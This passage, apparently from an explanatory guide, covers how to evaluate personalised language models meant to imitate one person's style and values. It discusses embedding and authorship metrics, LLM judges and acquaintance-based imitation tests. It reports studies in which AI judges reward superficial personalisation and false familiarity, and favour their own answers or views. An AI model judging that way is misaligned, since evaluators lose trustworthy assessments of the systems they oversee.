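where the xᵢ are the vectors of the m reference words, the yⱼ are those of the candidate, and xᵢ · yⱼ is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Precision does the same starting from the candidate's words, and F1 combines the two as before.

In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the reference is "people like foreign cars". BLEU gives a higher score to "people like visiting places abroad" than to "consumers prefer imported cars". An embedding score can correctly rank the sentence about imported cars higher because "imported" is close in meaning to "foreign". It should also raise the score of the reply about the health centre.

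BERTScore helps less with the reversed reply. Every word in that reply also appears in Ana's message, and the vectors differ only because the neighbouring words have changed places. Zhang and colleagues found BERTScore more robust than older metrics on sentence pairs designed to fool paraphrase detectors, so its score probably reflects some of the difference. But the evaluator needs to know whether the two messages recommend the same thing, and sentences about funding clinics and galas are close in meaning for most purposes even when they recommend opposite things.

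### Recognising the author

Authorship verification tests whether the same person wrote two texts, which may be about different subjects, so it doesn't need a reference reply. A developer trains a model on many texts by known authors so that texts by the same author get similar vectors and texts by different authors get dissimilar ones. The evaluator can then use these vectors to compare the tested model's output with a sample of Ana's writing. This tests style more directly than word overlap does, since Ana rarely repeats a sentence but presumably keeps her writing habits.

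People also keep writing about the same subjects. Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022) point out in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?* that a verification model can therefore succeed by recognising an author's usual topics. If Ana is the only trustee who mentions bed sores, a message about bed sores will look like hers however it is written. To prevent this, the researchers choose training examples so that topic doesn't help. The model gets two texts by one author from different conversations, and a third text by someone else from one of those conversations, as *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) explains. Wegmann and colleagues found that the resulting vectors depended less on content than vectors trained without this control, or with control only for the text's broad domain.

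Topic complicates the results of the largest study of how well models imitate ordinary writers' styles, *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took texts by 400 journalists, office workers, forum users and bloggers. They gave six language models a short summary of one text by each person and five samples of that person's other writing, and had the models write a new version of the text. As a control, they gave four of the models only the summary. Verification models then judged whether each output and the original text had the same author, and attribution models picked the output's likeliest author from a list. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

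| Kind of writing | Passed verification, with samples | Passed verification, no samples | Right author in top five, with samples | Right author in top five, no samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 97% | 94% | 92% | 88% |
| Email | 96% | 86% | 60% | 29% |
| Forum posts | 66% | 53% | 36% | 19% |
| Blogs | 21% | 10% | 44% | 20% |

The samples help in every case, most of all for email and blogs. But a model given none of a journalist's writing still passed as that journalist 94% of the time, and it can't have been copying a style it had no access to. Wang and colleagues explain the high attribution scores without samples by overlap in topic, since each journalist covers particular subjects. The same explanation probably applies to verification, where the two texts have the same content by design. If they had tested only with samples and only on news, they would have reported 97% and might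 have concluded that models could already imitate style.

The models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025. Current models may imitate blogs better, but that wouldn't make the news scores easier to interpret.

### Reading a score against a ceiling and a floor

To interpret a similarity of 0.5 between a model's output and Ana's writing, an evaluator needs to know how similar two samples of Ana's own writing are (the ceiling) and how similar her writing is to other people's (the floor). Zhang and colleagues used a similar floor for BERTScore. They averaged the scores of a million random sentence pairs to get a baseline b, then rescaled each score s to (s − b)/(1 − b), so that unrelated sentences would score about zero.

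Sawant (2026), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization*, measured a floor and a ceiling for personal style using posts by 50 bloggers. The main metric was LUAR, an authorship model trained on millions of Reddit posts. Sawant first tested LUAR on human blogs, where it scored a same-author pair higher than a different-author pair 96% of the time when comparing sets of five posts and 76% of the time when comparing single posts. The language model Qwen 3 32B then wrote posts from neutral summaries of the bloggers' real posts. It had only the summary in the control condition, and in the other three it also had sample posts, a written profile of the blogger's style, or sample posts together with posts by other bloggers as examples of what to avoid.

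| What was compared with the blogger's posts | LUAR similarity | Similarity in use of common words |
|---|---|---|
| The blogger's other posts (ceiling) | 0.756 | 0.742 |
| Posts by a different blogger (floor) | 0.626 | 0.695 |
| Model with no information about the blogger | 0.484 | 0.741 |
| Best of the three personalised versions | 0.508 | 0.761 |

The last column compares how often each text uses 60 common words such as "the" and "but". These scores fall in too narrow a range to show much about whether personalisation worked. A personalised model reached 0.761, which is above the ceiling, but the model with no information about the blogger reached 0.741, and different bloggers are nearly as similar to one another.

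LUAR has more room, and all the versions fell below its floor. On a scale where the floor is 0 and the ceiling is 1, the best personalised version is at

(0.508 − 0.626) / (0.756 − 0.626) = −0.91

so by this measure its posts were less like the blogger's than a stranger's posts were.

The reference points have to come from texts of the same length as those being scored. *PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026), a longer account of the same experiment, reports a floor of only 0.398 when each side of the comparison was a single post. A score of 0.50 would beat that floor but fall well below the five-post one. The prompt matters too, because an evaluator who gives the model the opening of Ana's real reply is giving it part of the answer. When Sawant used the first sentence of the real post as the prompt instead of a neutral summary, a language-model judge accepted 50% of the unpersonalised outputs as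 the blogger's work, up from 22%.

LUAR may give low scores simply because it detects machine-written text. Sawant replies that LUAR also distinguished between the bloggers the model was imitating. Two generated sets for the same blogger were more alike than two for different bloggers 92% of the time. LUAR therefore responds to more than machine origin, but machine origin could still be the main reason for the low scores. Two generated sets had an average similarity of 0.858 even when the model was imitating different people, so the model's own habits are the main influence on the scores.

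Human strangers are therefore a rather harsh floor for judging personalisation, and text that the same model wrote for somebody else is a fairer one. Sawant reports that generated posts had a similarity of 0.497 to the blogger they were meant for and 0.459 to the wrong blogger. With the wrong-blogger score as the floor, the model covered about 13% of the distance to the ceiling, since (0.497 − 0.459)/(0.756 − 0.459) = 0.13. Some of this small gain probably comes from topic, because the average includes the control posts, which the model wrote from the summary alone.

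Sawant tested only prompting, mainly with one mid-sized model, on English blogs from 1999 to 2004. The habits of a stronger model, or of one fine-tuned on a person's messages, might change more.

### Which metric to use

*Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested the metrics themselves. Each of its 636 test cases has a reference text and two candidates, and the metric must identify the candidate closer in style to the reference. Guessing would be right half the time. The texts come from eight sources, including emails, song lyrics, news, food reviews and scientific abstracts.

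The task has three levels of difficulty. In the easiest, one candidate is by the same author as the reference, and the other is a different kind of writing by a different author, such as a song lyric rather than an email. In the next, both candidates are the same kind of writing but have different authors. In the hardest, one language model writes both candidates in response to the same request, but is given a sample of the author's writing for only one of them. This last setting is closest to what an evaluator of a personalised model has to judge.

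| Metric | Different author, different kind of writing | Different author, same kind of writing | Same model, with or without the author's sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 86.9% | 70.0% | 63.1% |
| ROUGE-L | 85.4% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| StyleDistance (a style embedding) | 92.6% | 66.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4.1 as a judge | 96.1% | 80.7% | 67.8% |

GPT-4.1 was clearly the best individual metric in the two easier settings. In the hardest setting, its lead over BLEU, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L was small enough that it could have been due to chance. A majority vote among those three metrics and two style embeddings was right 68.2% of the time, without a language-model judge. Newer judges may do better, but an evaluator who only wants to measure style has good reason to start with the metrics that don't need a judge.

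None of these figures is high, though, and the answer key in the hardest setting is uncertain. Jangra and colleagues count the output written with the author's sample as the right answer, but the model may have ignored the sample or imitated it badly. They also suspect the models may have seen some of these public texts in training, which would inflate word overlap. Style is also partly a matter of opinion. In a small study with human raters, agreement was 64% on style and 78% on content.

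The metrics did worst on short texts. On Reddit posts, the best combination was right only 53.6% of the time in the hardest setting, and it did little better on emails. Ana's messages average ten words, so a style score for a single message would be nearly useless. The evaluator should pool a few dozen messages and score them together.

Different style metrics also disagree. Across Sawant's 1,000 generated posts, LUAR's scores had a correlation of only 0.03 with similarity in common words. Some of this is noise, since single posts are hard to score and one model wrote them all, but it is still a reason not to rely on one metric. Wang and colleagues found a similar conflict when they chose writing samples on the same topic as the text to be written, as a retrieval system would. Attribution accuracy on emails fell from 69% to 36%, while a separate measure based on vocabulary and grammar fell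 only from 72% to 70%. In *Privacy-Personalization Trade-offs in LLMs* (Arefin and Hammad, 2026), language-model judges preferred the model's imitations of 250 Twitter users to the users' real tweets about half the time, which suggests near-perfect imitation. LUAR scores for blogs did not suggest this, though the models and texts differed as well as the metric.

### Does wording reveal anything about values?

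Wording does reveal something about a person's values. If Ana writes "patients" where the treasurer writes "service users", the difference may reflect how each of them thinks about the charity. What she brings up without prompting is evidence of what she cares about, and authorship models pick up some of this through topic. A model that makes the wrong decision will also usually use some different words to express it. Real models seldom produce a perfect reversal like the one about the gala, so over thousands of replies, word overlap may well be a little higher when the decision is right.

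But a decision takes few words, and the score also counts every other word in the reply. In the earlier example about the legacy, Model A answered "Ambassador. Obvious. Do it." Suppose Ana's real answer was "Staff. Obvious. Do it." Model A matches three of her four words and scores 0.75 on ROUGE-1. Model B answers, "Having considered both proposals carefully, I would lean towards the additional staff, since patients would benefit directly." It makes the same decision as Ana but shares only the word "staff" with her answer, so it scores 0.10. This happens without a specially constructed reversal, because Ana is brief and Model B is wordy. Researchers have also found that overlap scores favour a model fine-tuned to copy someone's style.

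An evaluator can test whether a text metric provides evidence about values. For each of perhaps fifty of Ana's decisions, someone writes one version of her reply that keeps the decision in different words, and another that reverses the decision but keeps as many of her words as possible. If the metric doesn't reliably score the version with the original decision higher, it isn't useful as evidence about values. In the gala example, ROUGE-1 scores the version with the reversed decision 0.89 higher.

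### Using a style score as a control

A style score is more useful for checking a measure of values than for replacing one. The evaluator can use it to test the values score for discriminant validity, which here means that the values score shouldn't go up just because the model sounds like Ana.

The evaluator first checks the style metric on human writing. The metric should rate Ana's messages that were left out of the comparison sample as closer to that sample than other trustees' messages on the same subjects. The scores for Ana's messages also serve as the ceiling, and those for the other trustees' messages as the floor. The evaluator then also scores the style of every reply in the values test and compares replies that make the same decision.

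Say a panel rates from 0 to 10 how well each reply reflects Ana's values, with these invented averages:

| | Sounds like Ana | Doesn't sound like Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Makes her decision | 8 | 5 |
| Makes the opposite decision | 6 | 3 |

Making the right decision adds two points to the score here and sounding like Ana adds three, so the panel prefers a wrong decision in her voice to a right one in somebody else's. If the panel were measuring only values, the two columns would be the same. This check is as necessary for language-model judges as it is for human panels.

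The comparison has to be between replies with the same decision. Across models, style scores and value scores may rise together simply because more capable models are better at both, so an evaluator who required zero correlation across models would reject good measures of values.

Another check is to remove style from the model's records, as Park and colleagues did with their interview transcripts, but it is easy to remove too much. Arefin and Hammad had a language model neutralise the Twitter users' past posts, then used the neutral versions to guide the imitations. Judges now preferred the imitations only 13.0% of the time, even though meaning preservation was measured at 94.8%. However, the procedure removed family circumstances and other details of people's lives along with their slang, and those details may reveal a person's priorities. In Ana's records, the evaluator should rewrite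 the blunt sentences but keep what she wrote about the wards and the roof.

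## Using a language model as the judge

A language model can recognise that "I'd rather we paid for the health centre than a party" and "Fund the clinic, not the gala" express the same decision, which word-overlap scores can't do. Researchers therefore often use a second language model, called an LLM judge, to score the personalised model's output. A judge is cheap and can handle free-form replies, and the evaluator can ask it directly whether a reply reflects someone's values. But it will return a score even when its prompt contains too little information to judge this.

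| Set-up | What the judge receives besides the model's reply | What else could produce a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a reference | The reply Ana really sent | Copied wording, or a decision most trustees would make |
| Judging from a profile | A description of Ana, or some of her records | A generally good answer, a stereotype, or agreement with an inaccurate profile |
| Learned rubric | Yes-or-no criteria derived from Ana's past messages | Copied style |

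### Comparison with a reference

In this set-up, the evaluator gives the judge the chair's question, Ana's real reply and the model's reply, and asks how well the two replies match. The result depends heavily on the exact instruction. "Ambassador. Obvious. Do it." will do well against "Staff. Obvious. Do it." if the evaluator asks whether the same person could have written both, but it should fail if the evaluator asks only whether both replies recommend the same thing.

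Even when the model's decision matches Ana's, the match could reflect ordinary good sense rather than learning her values. The evaluator also needs Ana's real reply to every question, so this set-up can't score the model on questions she has never answered.

### Judging from a profile

A judge with a profile of Ana can score replies to new questions. *PREF* (Fu, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) does this in three steps. A language model first lists what any good answer to the question should cover, ignoring the person. It then reorders the list to fit the person's preferences and adds anything missing to make a rubric. Finally, it scores the answer against the rubric. For the legacy question, the first list might include cost, legal duties and publicity, and the second step would put patient care at the top.

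Fu and colleagues tested this on 200 questions with four candidate answers each, only one of which suited the person. A question might ask for a Japanese dish to recommend to someone who dislikes fish. Three models chose the right answer 27% to 37% of the time with their default prompt and 92% to 97% with the full procedure. But adding just one sentence telling them to consider the preference raised their accuracy to 84% to 91%. Removing the step that adapts the rubric to the person hardly changed the accuracy of one model, Llama 3 70B, possibly because the scoring step also receives the preference directly.

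These results show that a judge can apply a written preference, but not that the profile is accurate. If Ana's profile lists publicity as a priority because she once praised a poster, the judge will score the ambassador too highly.

A judge may also pick the right answer without using the profile. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, built 2,830 pairs of answers to real people's questions. In each pair, a language model wrote one answer to meet the asker's personal criteria and the other to avoid meeting them. Human raters scored the first kind of answer about 4.9 out of 5 on these criteria and the second about 1.5. With no information about the person, the best judge still picked the right answer 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the topic, compared with 50% for guessing.

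Ma and colleagues attribute this to overlap between what these people wanted and what most people want. The answers that avoided the personal criteria also scored 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on factuality, relevance and helpfulness, which probably helped the judge. An evaluator who had given the judge a profile and seen 76% might have credited the profile for the result.

Accuracy fell when Ma and colleagues included as many as ten items from the person's real history in the prompt. It recovered, and often passed its original level, when a separately trained model first turned the history into a list of likely criteria.

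### Rubrics learned from a person's history

In *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*, Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train a model to write such criteria. The model reads some of a person's past texts and proposes simple yes-or-no tests. A filter checks each test against those texts and, at its strictest setting, keeps only the tests that every text passes. A new text's score is the share of the remaining tests it passes.

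In training, the model earns a reward when its criteria score a text the person wrote higher than several imitations by personalised models. Without this part of the reward, it learned to write criteria so lenient that, on two of the three tasks, almost every text passed regardless of who wrote it. The table shows how many texts met all of a person's criteria after the full training.

| Text | Amazon reviews | Reddit posts | News headlines |
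|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own | 93% | 85% | 83% |
| Best imitation | 91% | 77% | 81% |
| Unpersonalised model | 27% | 22% | 33% |

The criteria separate the person clearly from an unpersonalised model, but only narrowly from the best imitations. Qiu and colleagues gave a plain judge the same history and asked it for a score from 1 to 5. It did worse, rating generic output above people's real Reddit posts, and its scores for headlines showed no clear pattern.

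This method has a serious problem as a test of values, because it can favor criteria that describe style. "Opens with a verdict of one or two words" might be true of all 200 of Ana's messages, but "Puts patient care above publicity" applies to only the 20 in which the two conflict, so a strict filter may well drop it. The training also rewards whatever separates Ana from her imitators, which will often be phrasing, and Qiu and colleagues describe the learned criteria as capturing stable stylistic preferences. An evaluator testing values could instead derive the criteria from Ana's decisions alone and reward those that separate her votes from other trustees' votes.

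### Synthetic users and real ones

*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) compares the verdicts of LLM judges with those of a tool's intended users. The tool, MyScholarQA, does "deep research": it searches the scientific literature and writes a long report with citations. The user first selects some papers, from which a language model infers a profile of the user's knowledge, research style, writing style, audience and positions. When the user asks a question, the tool proposes actions, such as adding a section on metrics. The user approves or edits these, and the tool writes a report that follows them.

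The researchers began with the usual kind of evaluation. They created synthetic users by grouping computer-science papers by first author, then matched these users with research questions to make 572 test cases. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge and adjusted its prompts until its judgments agreed well with those of one of the researchers.

The judge preferred the tool's personalised actions to generic ones 91% to 95% of the time, depending on which model had proposed them. The tool's reports also beat those of five other systems on three of five measures. In an early trial, though, five users liked the personalised and generic actions about equally, at around 60%.

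The team then held 90-minute interviews with 21 computer scientists who already used deep research tools. The participants brought five papers and three questions of their own, and thought aloud as they reviewed the tool's output. They were satisfied with 73% of the profile statements, actions and resulting report content. From their complaints about the rest, Balepur and colleagues identified nine common errors, none of which the offline metrics had measured.

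| Part of the output | Error | Share of complaints about that part |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Uses terms or details that don't fit the user's field | 28% |
| Profile | Applies something to the user in general that is true of only some papers | 18% |
| Profile | Presents a convention of the field as a personal trait | 13% |
| Profile | Draws a false contrast ("You are X, not Y") | 12% |
| Action | Is too narrow | 44% |
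| Action | Strays from the question | 24% |
| Report | Is too vague to be informative | 38% |
| Report | Has the wrong style or format | 25% |
| Report | Ignores part of what the action required | 23% |

Some of these errors would be just as damaging in a profile of someone's values. The profile might include a general principle based on one angry email from Ana, or present concern for patients as her distinctive trait when every hospice trustee shares it.

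To test whether the judge had missed the errors only because it hadn't been asked about them, the researchers took outputs that a user had disliked because of a given error. They matched each with two outputs that the same user had liked, one random and one similar in style. Four judges received the information the user had, a definition of the error and six examples, then predicted whether the user was satisfied. Always answering "satisfied" would be right two-thirds of the time, and no judge did significantly better than that on any error. Changing the number of examples or removing the definition didn't help.

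A judge with a modest ability to predict satisfaction could still have failed this test. With 60 test items, a judge would need to get 47 right, or 78%, to beat the two-thirds baseline at the usual 5% significance level, and the study used a stricter threshold because it made many comparisons. But modest ability isn't enough to justify replacing the user's verdict with the judge's.

Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one tool in one setting, and that a different prompt or a model trained on many real users' ratings might do better. They also point out weaknesses in their interviews. Participants had to guess how useful a report would be later, and one avoided complex actions until convinced the tool could handle the basics. A person could also be satisfied with a literature report written by a tool that has learned nothing about their priorities.

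Most research on personalisation has no such check. The team examined 31 personalisation papers from the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading conference on language technology. All 31 used offline evaluation, and only two also ran studies with real users.

### A benchmark with random preferences

Judges go wrong partly because they reward the appearance of personalisation. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, told a model to write as if it knew the user well, but gave it no information about any user. The judge's personalisation rating rose from 1.9 to 8.9 out of 10, while its quality rating fell from 8.1 to 6.5. When the judge had a profile to check the answers against, the personalisation rating still rose, by 12% with one kind of profile and 120% with another.

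The Arbitrary Preference Mapping benchmark removes the reward for such tricks. Its simulated users have traits that show in their writing, such as enthusiasm or anxiety, and preferences about the answers they get, such as wanting them to be persuasive or casual. A hidden random table links the traits to the preferences. Enthusiastic users may want persuasive answers in one run and answers that avoid persuasion in the next, so stereotypes about enthusiastic people don't help predict what they want.

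The score of an answer y for user u is

r = Σⱼ pᵤⱼ × Jⱼ(y)

where Jⱼ(y) is the judge's rating of how strongly the answer shows property j. The weight pᵤⱼ is positive if the user wants that property, negative if the user wants to avoid it, and zero if the user doesn't care. The judge rates one property at a time and never has to say how good or how personalised the answer is.

Suppose a model writes an answer without using any information about the user, and the judge gives it 9 for persuasiveness, perhaps because it gives every answer a high score for persuasiveness. Of the random tables in which persuasiveness matters to this user, half make it desirable and half undesirable, so the 9 contributes zero to the score on average. The same is true of every other property, so an unpersonalised model has an expected score of exactly zero, however biased the judge is. A model can score above zero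 on average only by using the user's history.

The personalisation methods learn the hidden links from the simulated reactions of 4,000 training users. For each of 1,000 new users, they must then infer the user's preferences from two earlier prompts. The most successful method, routing, trains a classifier to predict which property matters most to a user and in which direction, then instructs the model to write accordingly. The table gives the ratio of wins to losses against an unpersonalised answer.

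| Method | Qwen 3.5 27B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| Examples from similar users | 1.17 | 0.99 |
| Routing | 1.79 | 1.40 |
| Routing with the true preference supplied | 2.88 | 1.64 |

A ratio of 1.79 means winning 64% of the comparisons that weren't ties. The larger model won 74% when the true preference was supplied, so much of the difficulty lay in working out what the user wanted. Routing reached a ratio of 2.21 with four earlier prompts per user instead of two. Even supplying the true preference doesn't guarantee a win, because a short factual question leaves little room for style.

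The benchmark tests style preferences rather than values, because a user who likes persuasive answers doesn't have to give up anything to get them. It evaluates methods for building personalised models and can't be applied to a finished model of Ana, because nobody can assign her preferences at random. The users are synthetic, the same language model wrote their prompts and judged the answers, and the researchers had to choose the list of properties in advance. But the idea could be extended to values, with a hidden table that links simulated people's traits to the trade-offs they would make.

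### What judges favour

*Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) describes features that can raise a judge's score without making an answer better, including length, polite or emotional wording, and references to authorities, even irrelevant or invented ones. All of these would favor Model B's courteous paragraphs over "No. Fix the roof first."

The biases vary from judge to judge. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), bias towards style, including formatting, ranged from 0.10 to 0.76 before correction. Bias towards length differed between model families, so a correction that works for one company's judge may fail for another's.

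*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) found that several judges had a bias specific to personalisation. They gave higher scores to answers that explicitly mentioned a fact about the user, as in "Given your interest in machine learning", while human raters showed almost no preference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the opposite bias and gave such answers lower scores. Across the five models tested, those that mentioned users' attributes more often in their own answers also tended to reward such mentions more as judges.

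Judges also favour their own output. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked their own and one another's answers to medical questions. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges placed it, and even the models with the weakest answers did this. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the bias persisted when judges scored against a rubric, and that it was stronger for outputs that the judge recognised as its own. The bias can extend to related models, according to research reviewed in *Who Judges Matters* (2026), although some of the apparent favouritism may reflect better answers.

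*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2026) investigates why judges favour their own answers. Each judge compared its answer to a reading-comprehension question with another model's, where one was right and the other wrong. Replacing two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to recognise it, and less likely to prefer it when it was wrong. Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove the stylistic difference completely by having the judge paraphrase the other model's answer. This made the bias worse. With style no longer a factor, the judges favoured the answer whose content they agreed with.

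In a test of values, this would be more serious than a preference for familiar phrasing. A judge that would accept the free television coverage Ana turns down may give a low score to a model that answers exactly as she would.

### When judges agree with people

Other studies report much better results. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that operate a phone on someone's behalf, the judge and human annotators agreed on 95.7% of the criteria they checked. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), a judge chose which of two answers was more personalised and useful, and its choice matched that of the majority of human annotators 90% of the time.

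Researchers often report such results as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With two answers to choose from, chance agreement is about 50%, so 90% agreement gives a kappa of (0.90 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.80. The kappa for *iPrefBench* was 0.89. Ma and colleagues also found that a judge given a person's criteria agreed with human ratings on 97.5% of their pairs.

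These figures don't contradict the judges' failure in the deep research study, because the tasks were different. In the studies with high agreement, the judge and the annotators worked from the same profile or criteria. The annotators weren't the people described, and in the study with 90% agreement they were nine computer-science graduate students. The results show that a judge can apply a written description about as well as a careful outsider. In the deep research study, Balepur's team asked judges to predict how particular people would react, which requires knowing things about them that may not be written down. If Ana writes her own criteria, such as "I'd refuse publicity that takes nurses off the ward", a judge may be quite good at checking replies against them.

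Low agreement between a judge and human raters can reflect disagreement among the raters rather than a fault in the judge. The best judge Zhang and colleagues tested had a correlation of only about 0.37 with human ratings of personalised answers, but the human raters' correlation with each other was only 0.33. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), one judge's agreement with six annotators on the same task ranged from 71% to 97%, so an evaluator who had recruited only one of them could have badly misjudged its reliability.

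Agreement between two model judges is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because the models could share errors. When *iPrefBench* replaced its judge with another model, the two agreed on 95.9% of criteria. Zhang and colleagues had five models and three people decide which facts about a user were relevant to a question. The average kappa was 0.60 between models but only 0.30 between models and people. The models marked far more facts as relevant than the people did.

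### Checks before trusting a judge

The most important check is to compare the judge's ratings with the person's own. *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026) shows how to do this for systems that recommend products or films. The evaluator builds a description of each user from 80% of the user's ratings, and the judge uses it to rate the items in the other 20%. The evaluator then measures how far the judge's ratings differ from the user's, and whether both sets of ratings rank the competing systems in the same order, since a judge that rates everything too high may still rank the systems correctly.

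The evaluator could ask Ana to mark 80 of the model's replies as decisions she would or wouldn't make, without showing her the judge's verdicts. Suppose the results are as follows.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Ana accepts | 50 | 6 |
| Ana rejects | 14 | 10 |

The judge agrees with Ana on 60 of the 80 replies, or 75%. But a judge that accepted every reply would agree with her on 70%, and the kappa is only 0.34. The evaluator most needs to catch the replies that Ana rejected, and the judge accepted 14 of those 24.

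As a second check, the evaluator has the judge score the same replies again, with the treasurer's priorities in place of Ana's and everything else unchanged. The replies should concern questions on which the two trustees disagree. Suppose the treasurer would rather have the gala than the nurse. If a reply in favour of the nurse scores 8 with Ana's profile and 7.5 with the treasurer's, the judge is hardly using the profile. The evaluator can also include some replies with false familiarity, such as "Knowing how much the wards mean to you, I'd book the gala", to see whether that wording raises the score.

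The third check is to rewrite all the replies in a neutral style and score them again. If Model A's score falls and Model B's doesn't, the judge was rewarding Ana's voice. Given Mahbub and Feng's results, the evaluator should use a model other than the judge to rewrite the replies, preferably one from a different family, and confirm that each rewrite keeps the original decision. When the judge compares two replies, the evaluator should also run each comparison in both orders and set aside verdicts that change, as Mahbub and Feng did.

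A neutral rewrite can't remove the judge's bias toward decisions it would recommend. To measure this bias, the evaluator can ask the judge for its own recommendation on each question without giving it any profile, then compare its accuracy on the questions where Ana agrees with that recommendation and the questions where she doesn't. If the judge is accurate only when Ana agrees with it, its scores are weak evidence of whether the model has learned her values.

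## Asking acquaintances to pick out the real person

A language-model judge has only the information in its prompt, but Ana's fellow trustees have sat through years of meetings with her. They may sense that a reply is wrong for her even if they couldn't write down why. Several research teams have used acquaintances as judges. The judges read anonymous replies or chat with a partner whose name they can't see, then try to identify the real person. This is a variant of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

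### Setting up the test

The three main studies use different formats. In *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), judges ranked written replies to the same question. In *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025), judges chatted with one partner, who was either someone they knew or a model imitating that person. *Who are you?* (2026) introduced the Personal Imitation Game, in which the judge chats with the real person and an impostor at the same time.

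| | Individual Turing Test | IMPersona | Personal Imitation Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people the models imitated | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| Judges | 7 acquaintances, 5 strangers | 114 people who knew the person at least slightly | 20 friends |
| Task | Rank six replies | Chat for three minutes, then say "human" or "AI" | Chat for up to ten minutes, then say which partner is the real person |
| Example of a topic | "What news did you see recently?" | Whether pineapple belongs on pizza | How to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper |

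Judges who can ask anything will ask for trivia, which doesn't test values. "What did I give you for your birthday last year?" would expose most impostors, but a model that can search the right emails would pass. The Personal Imitation Game therefore sets a topic for each round, and in its human-only version a player who asked unrelated personal questions lost that round's prize. Timing can also give a model away, so Shi and colleagues delayed its messages to match the typing speed of the person it was imitating.

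The evaluator also has to choose the judges. Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, separates resemblance to a particular person from resemblance to people in general, and observes that "a stranger, a colleague, and a spouse are different instruments". Judges can also fall between stranger and acquaintance. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, they were strangers who first read some of a user's past conversations. However, the researchers told them to go by posting history and writing style, so their verdicts partly measure style.

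### Strangers and acquaintances

A volunteer gave Guo and colleagues about 73,000 private messages spanning more than ten years. They used these to build five imitators of the volunteer, all based on the same small language model, Qwen2.5-7B. One was fine-tuned on the messages, one used retrieval, and one used a memory system called A-Mem. The other two combined fine-tuning with retrieval or with A-Mem.

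The volunteer and the imitators answered 60 prompts. Thirty were everyday conversation, and thirty asked for opinions, such as "When reading news, do you care more about facts or opinions?" For each prompt, the judges ranked the six replies by how likely each was to come from the volunteer. The seven acquaintances had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years, and none was a close relative. The five strangers received only a short profile of the volunteer's work, education and demographics.

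The strangers ranked the replies from the A-Mem model without fine-tuning significantly higher than the volunteer's own. The acquaintances ranked the volunteer's replies first more often than any imitator's, and significantly preferred them to those of the best imitator, the model with both A-Mem and fine-tuning. They also ranked the strangers' favourite among the worst. The strangers may have rewarded fuller, more polished answers, as the crowd workers did with imitations of ChatGPT.

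The strangers were not guessing, though. Brunet measures how well a judge can tell two sources apart with

advantage = |2 × accuracy − 1|

which is 0 for a judge who tosses a coin and 1 for a judge who is always right or always wrong. By this measure, judges who consistently mistake the model for the person can tell the two apart very well. They are only wrong about which is which, and one example of the person's real writing might be enough to correct them.

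The acquaintances didn't necessarily recognise the volunteer in most cases, because with six candidates a reply can be ranked first more often than any other and still come first well under half the time. The significance tests also treat the rankings as independent, although they come from a handful of people judging one person.

Other knowledgeable judges have had mixed success. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on Daniel Dennett's work and asked both Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions. Experts on Dennett's work had to find his real answer among four generated ones. They succeeded 51% of the time. Guessing would have given 20%, and the researchers had expected 80%. In *The Wade Test* (Choudhury, Vanneste and Zohrehvand, 2024), a company's employees correctly identified answers by an AI imitating their chief executive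 59% of the time.

### Style from fine-tuning, opinions from retrieval

The two combined models did best with the acquaintances, followed by the fine-tuned model, with the retrieval and memory models last. Fine-tuning helped most with everyday conversation, where tone and brevity matter. Retrieval and memory helped more with the opinion prompts because they gave the model access to things the volunteer had said.

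The models' opinions were not necessarily correct. When asked about films, the fine-tuned model chose mysteries and science fiction, the retrieval model chose action and fantasy, and the model with both fine-tuning and retrieval chose science fiction. Guo and colleagues use these replies to illustrate the difference between style and detail, but don't give the volunteer's own answer. A specific reply, such as one that mentions *The Lord of the Rings*, may seem well informed even if it gets the person's taste wrong.

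Guo and colleagues also scored the model's replies by their word overlap with the volunteer's. They used BLEU-1, which counts matching single words, and recall, which is the share of the real reply's words that the model also used.

| Model | BLEU-1 | ROUGE-L | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 0.158 | 0.150 | 0.213 |
| Retrieval | 0.101 | 0.109 | 0.295 |
| Memory | 0.111 | 0.123 | 0.361 |
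| Fine-tuned with retrieval | 0.184 | 0.146 | 0.171 |
| Fine-tuned with memory | 0.198 | 0.146 | 0.159 |

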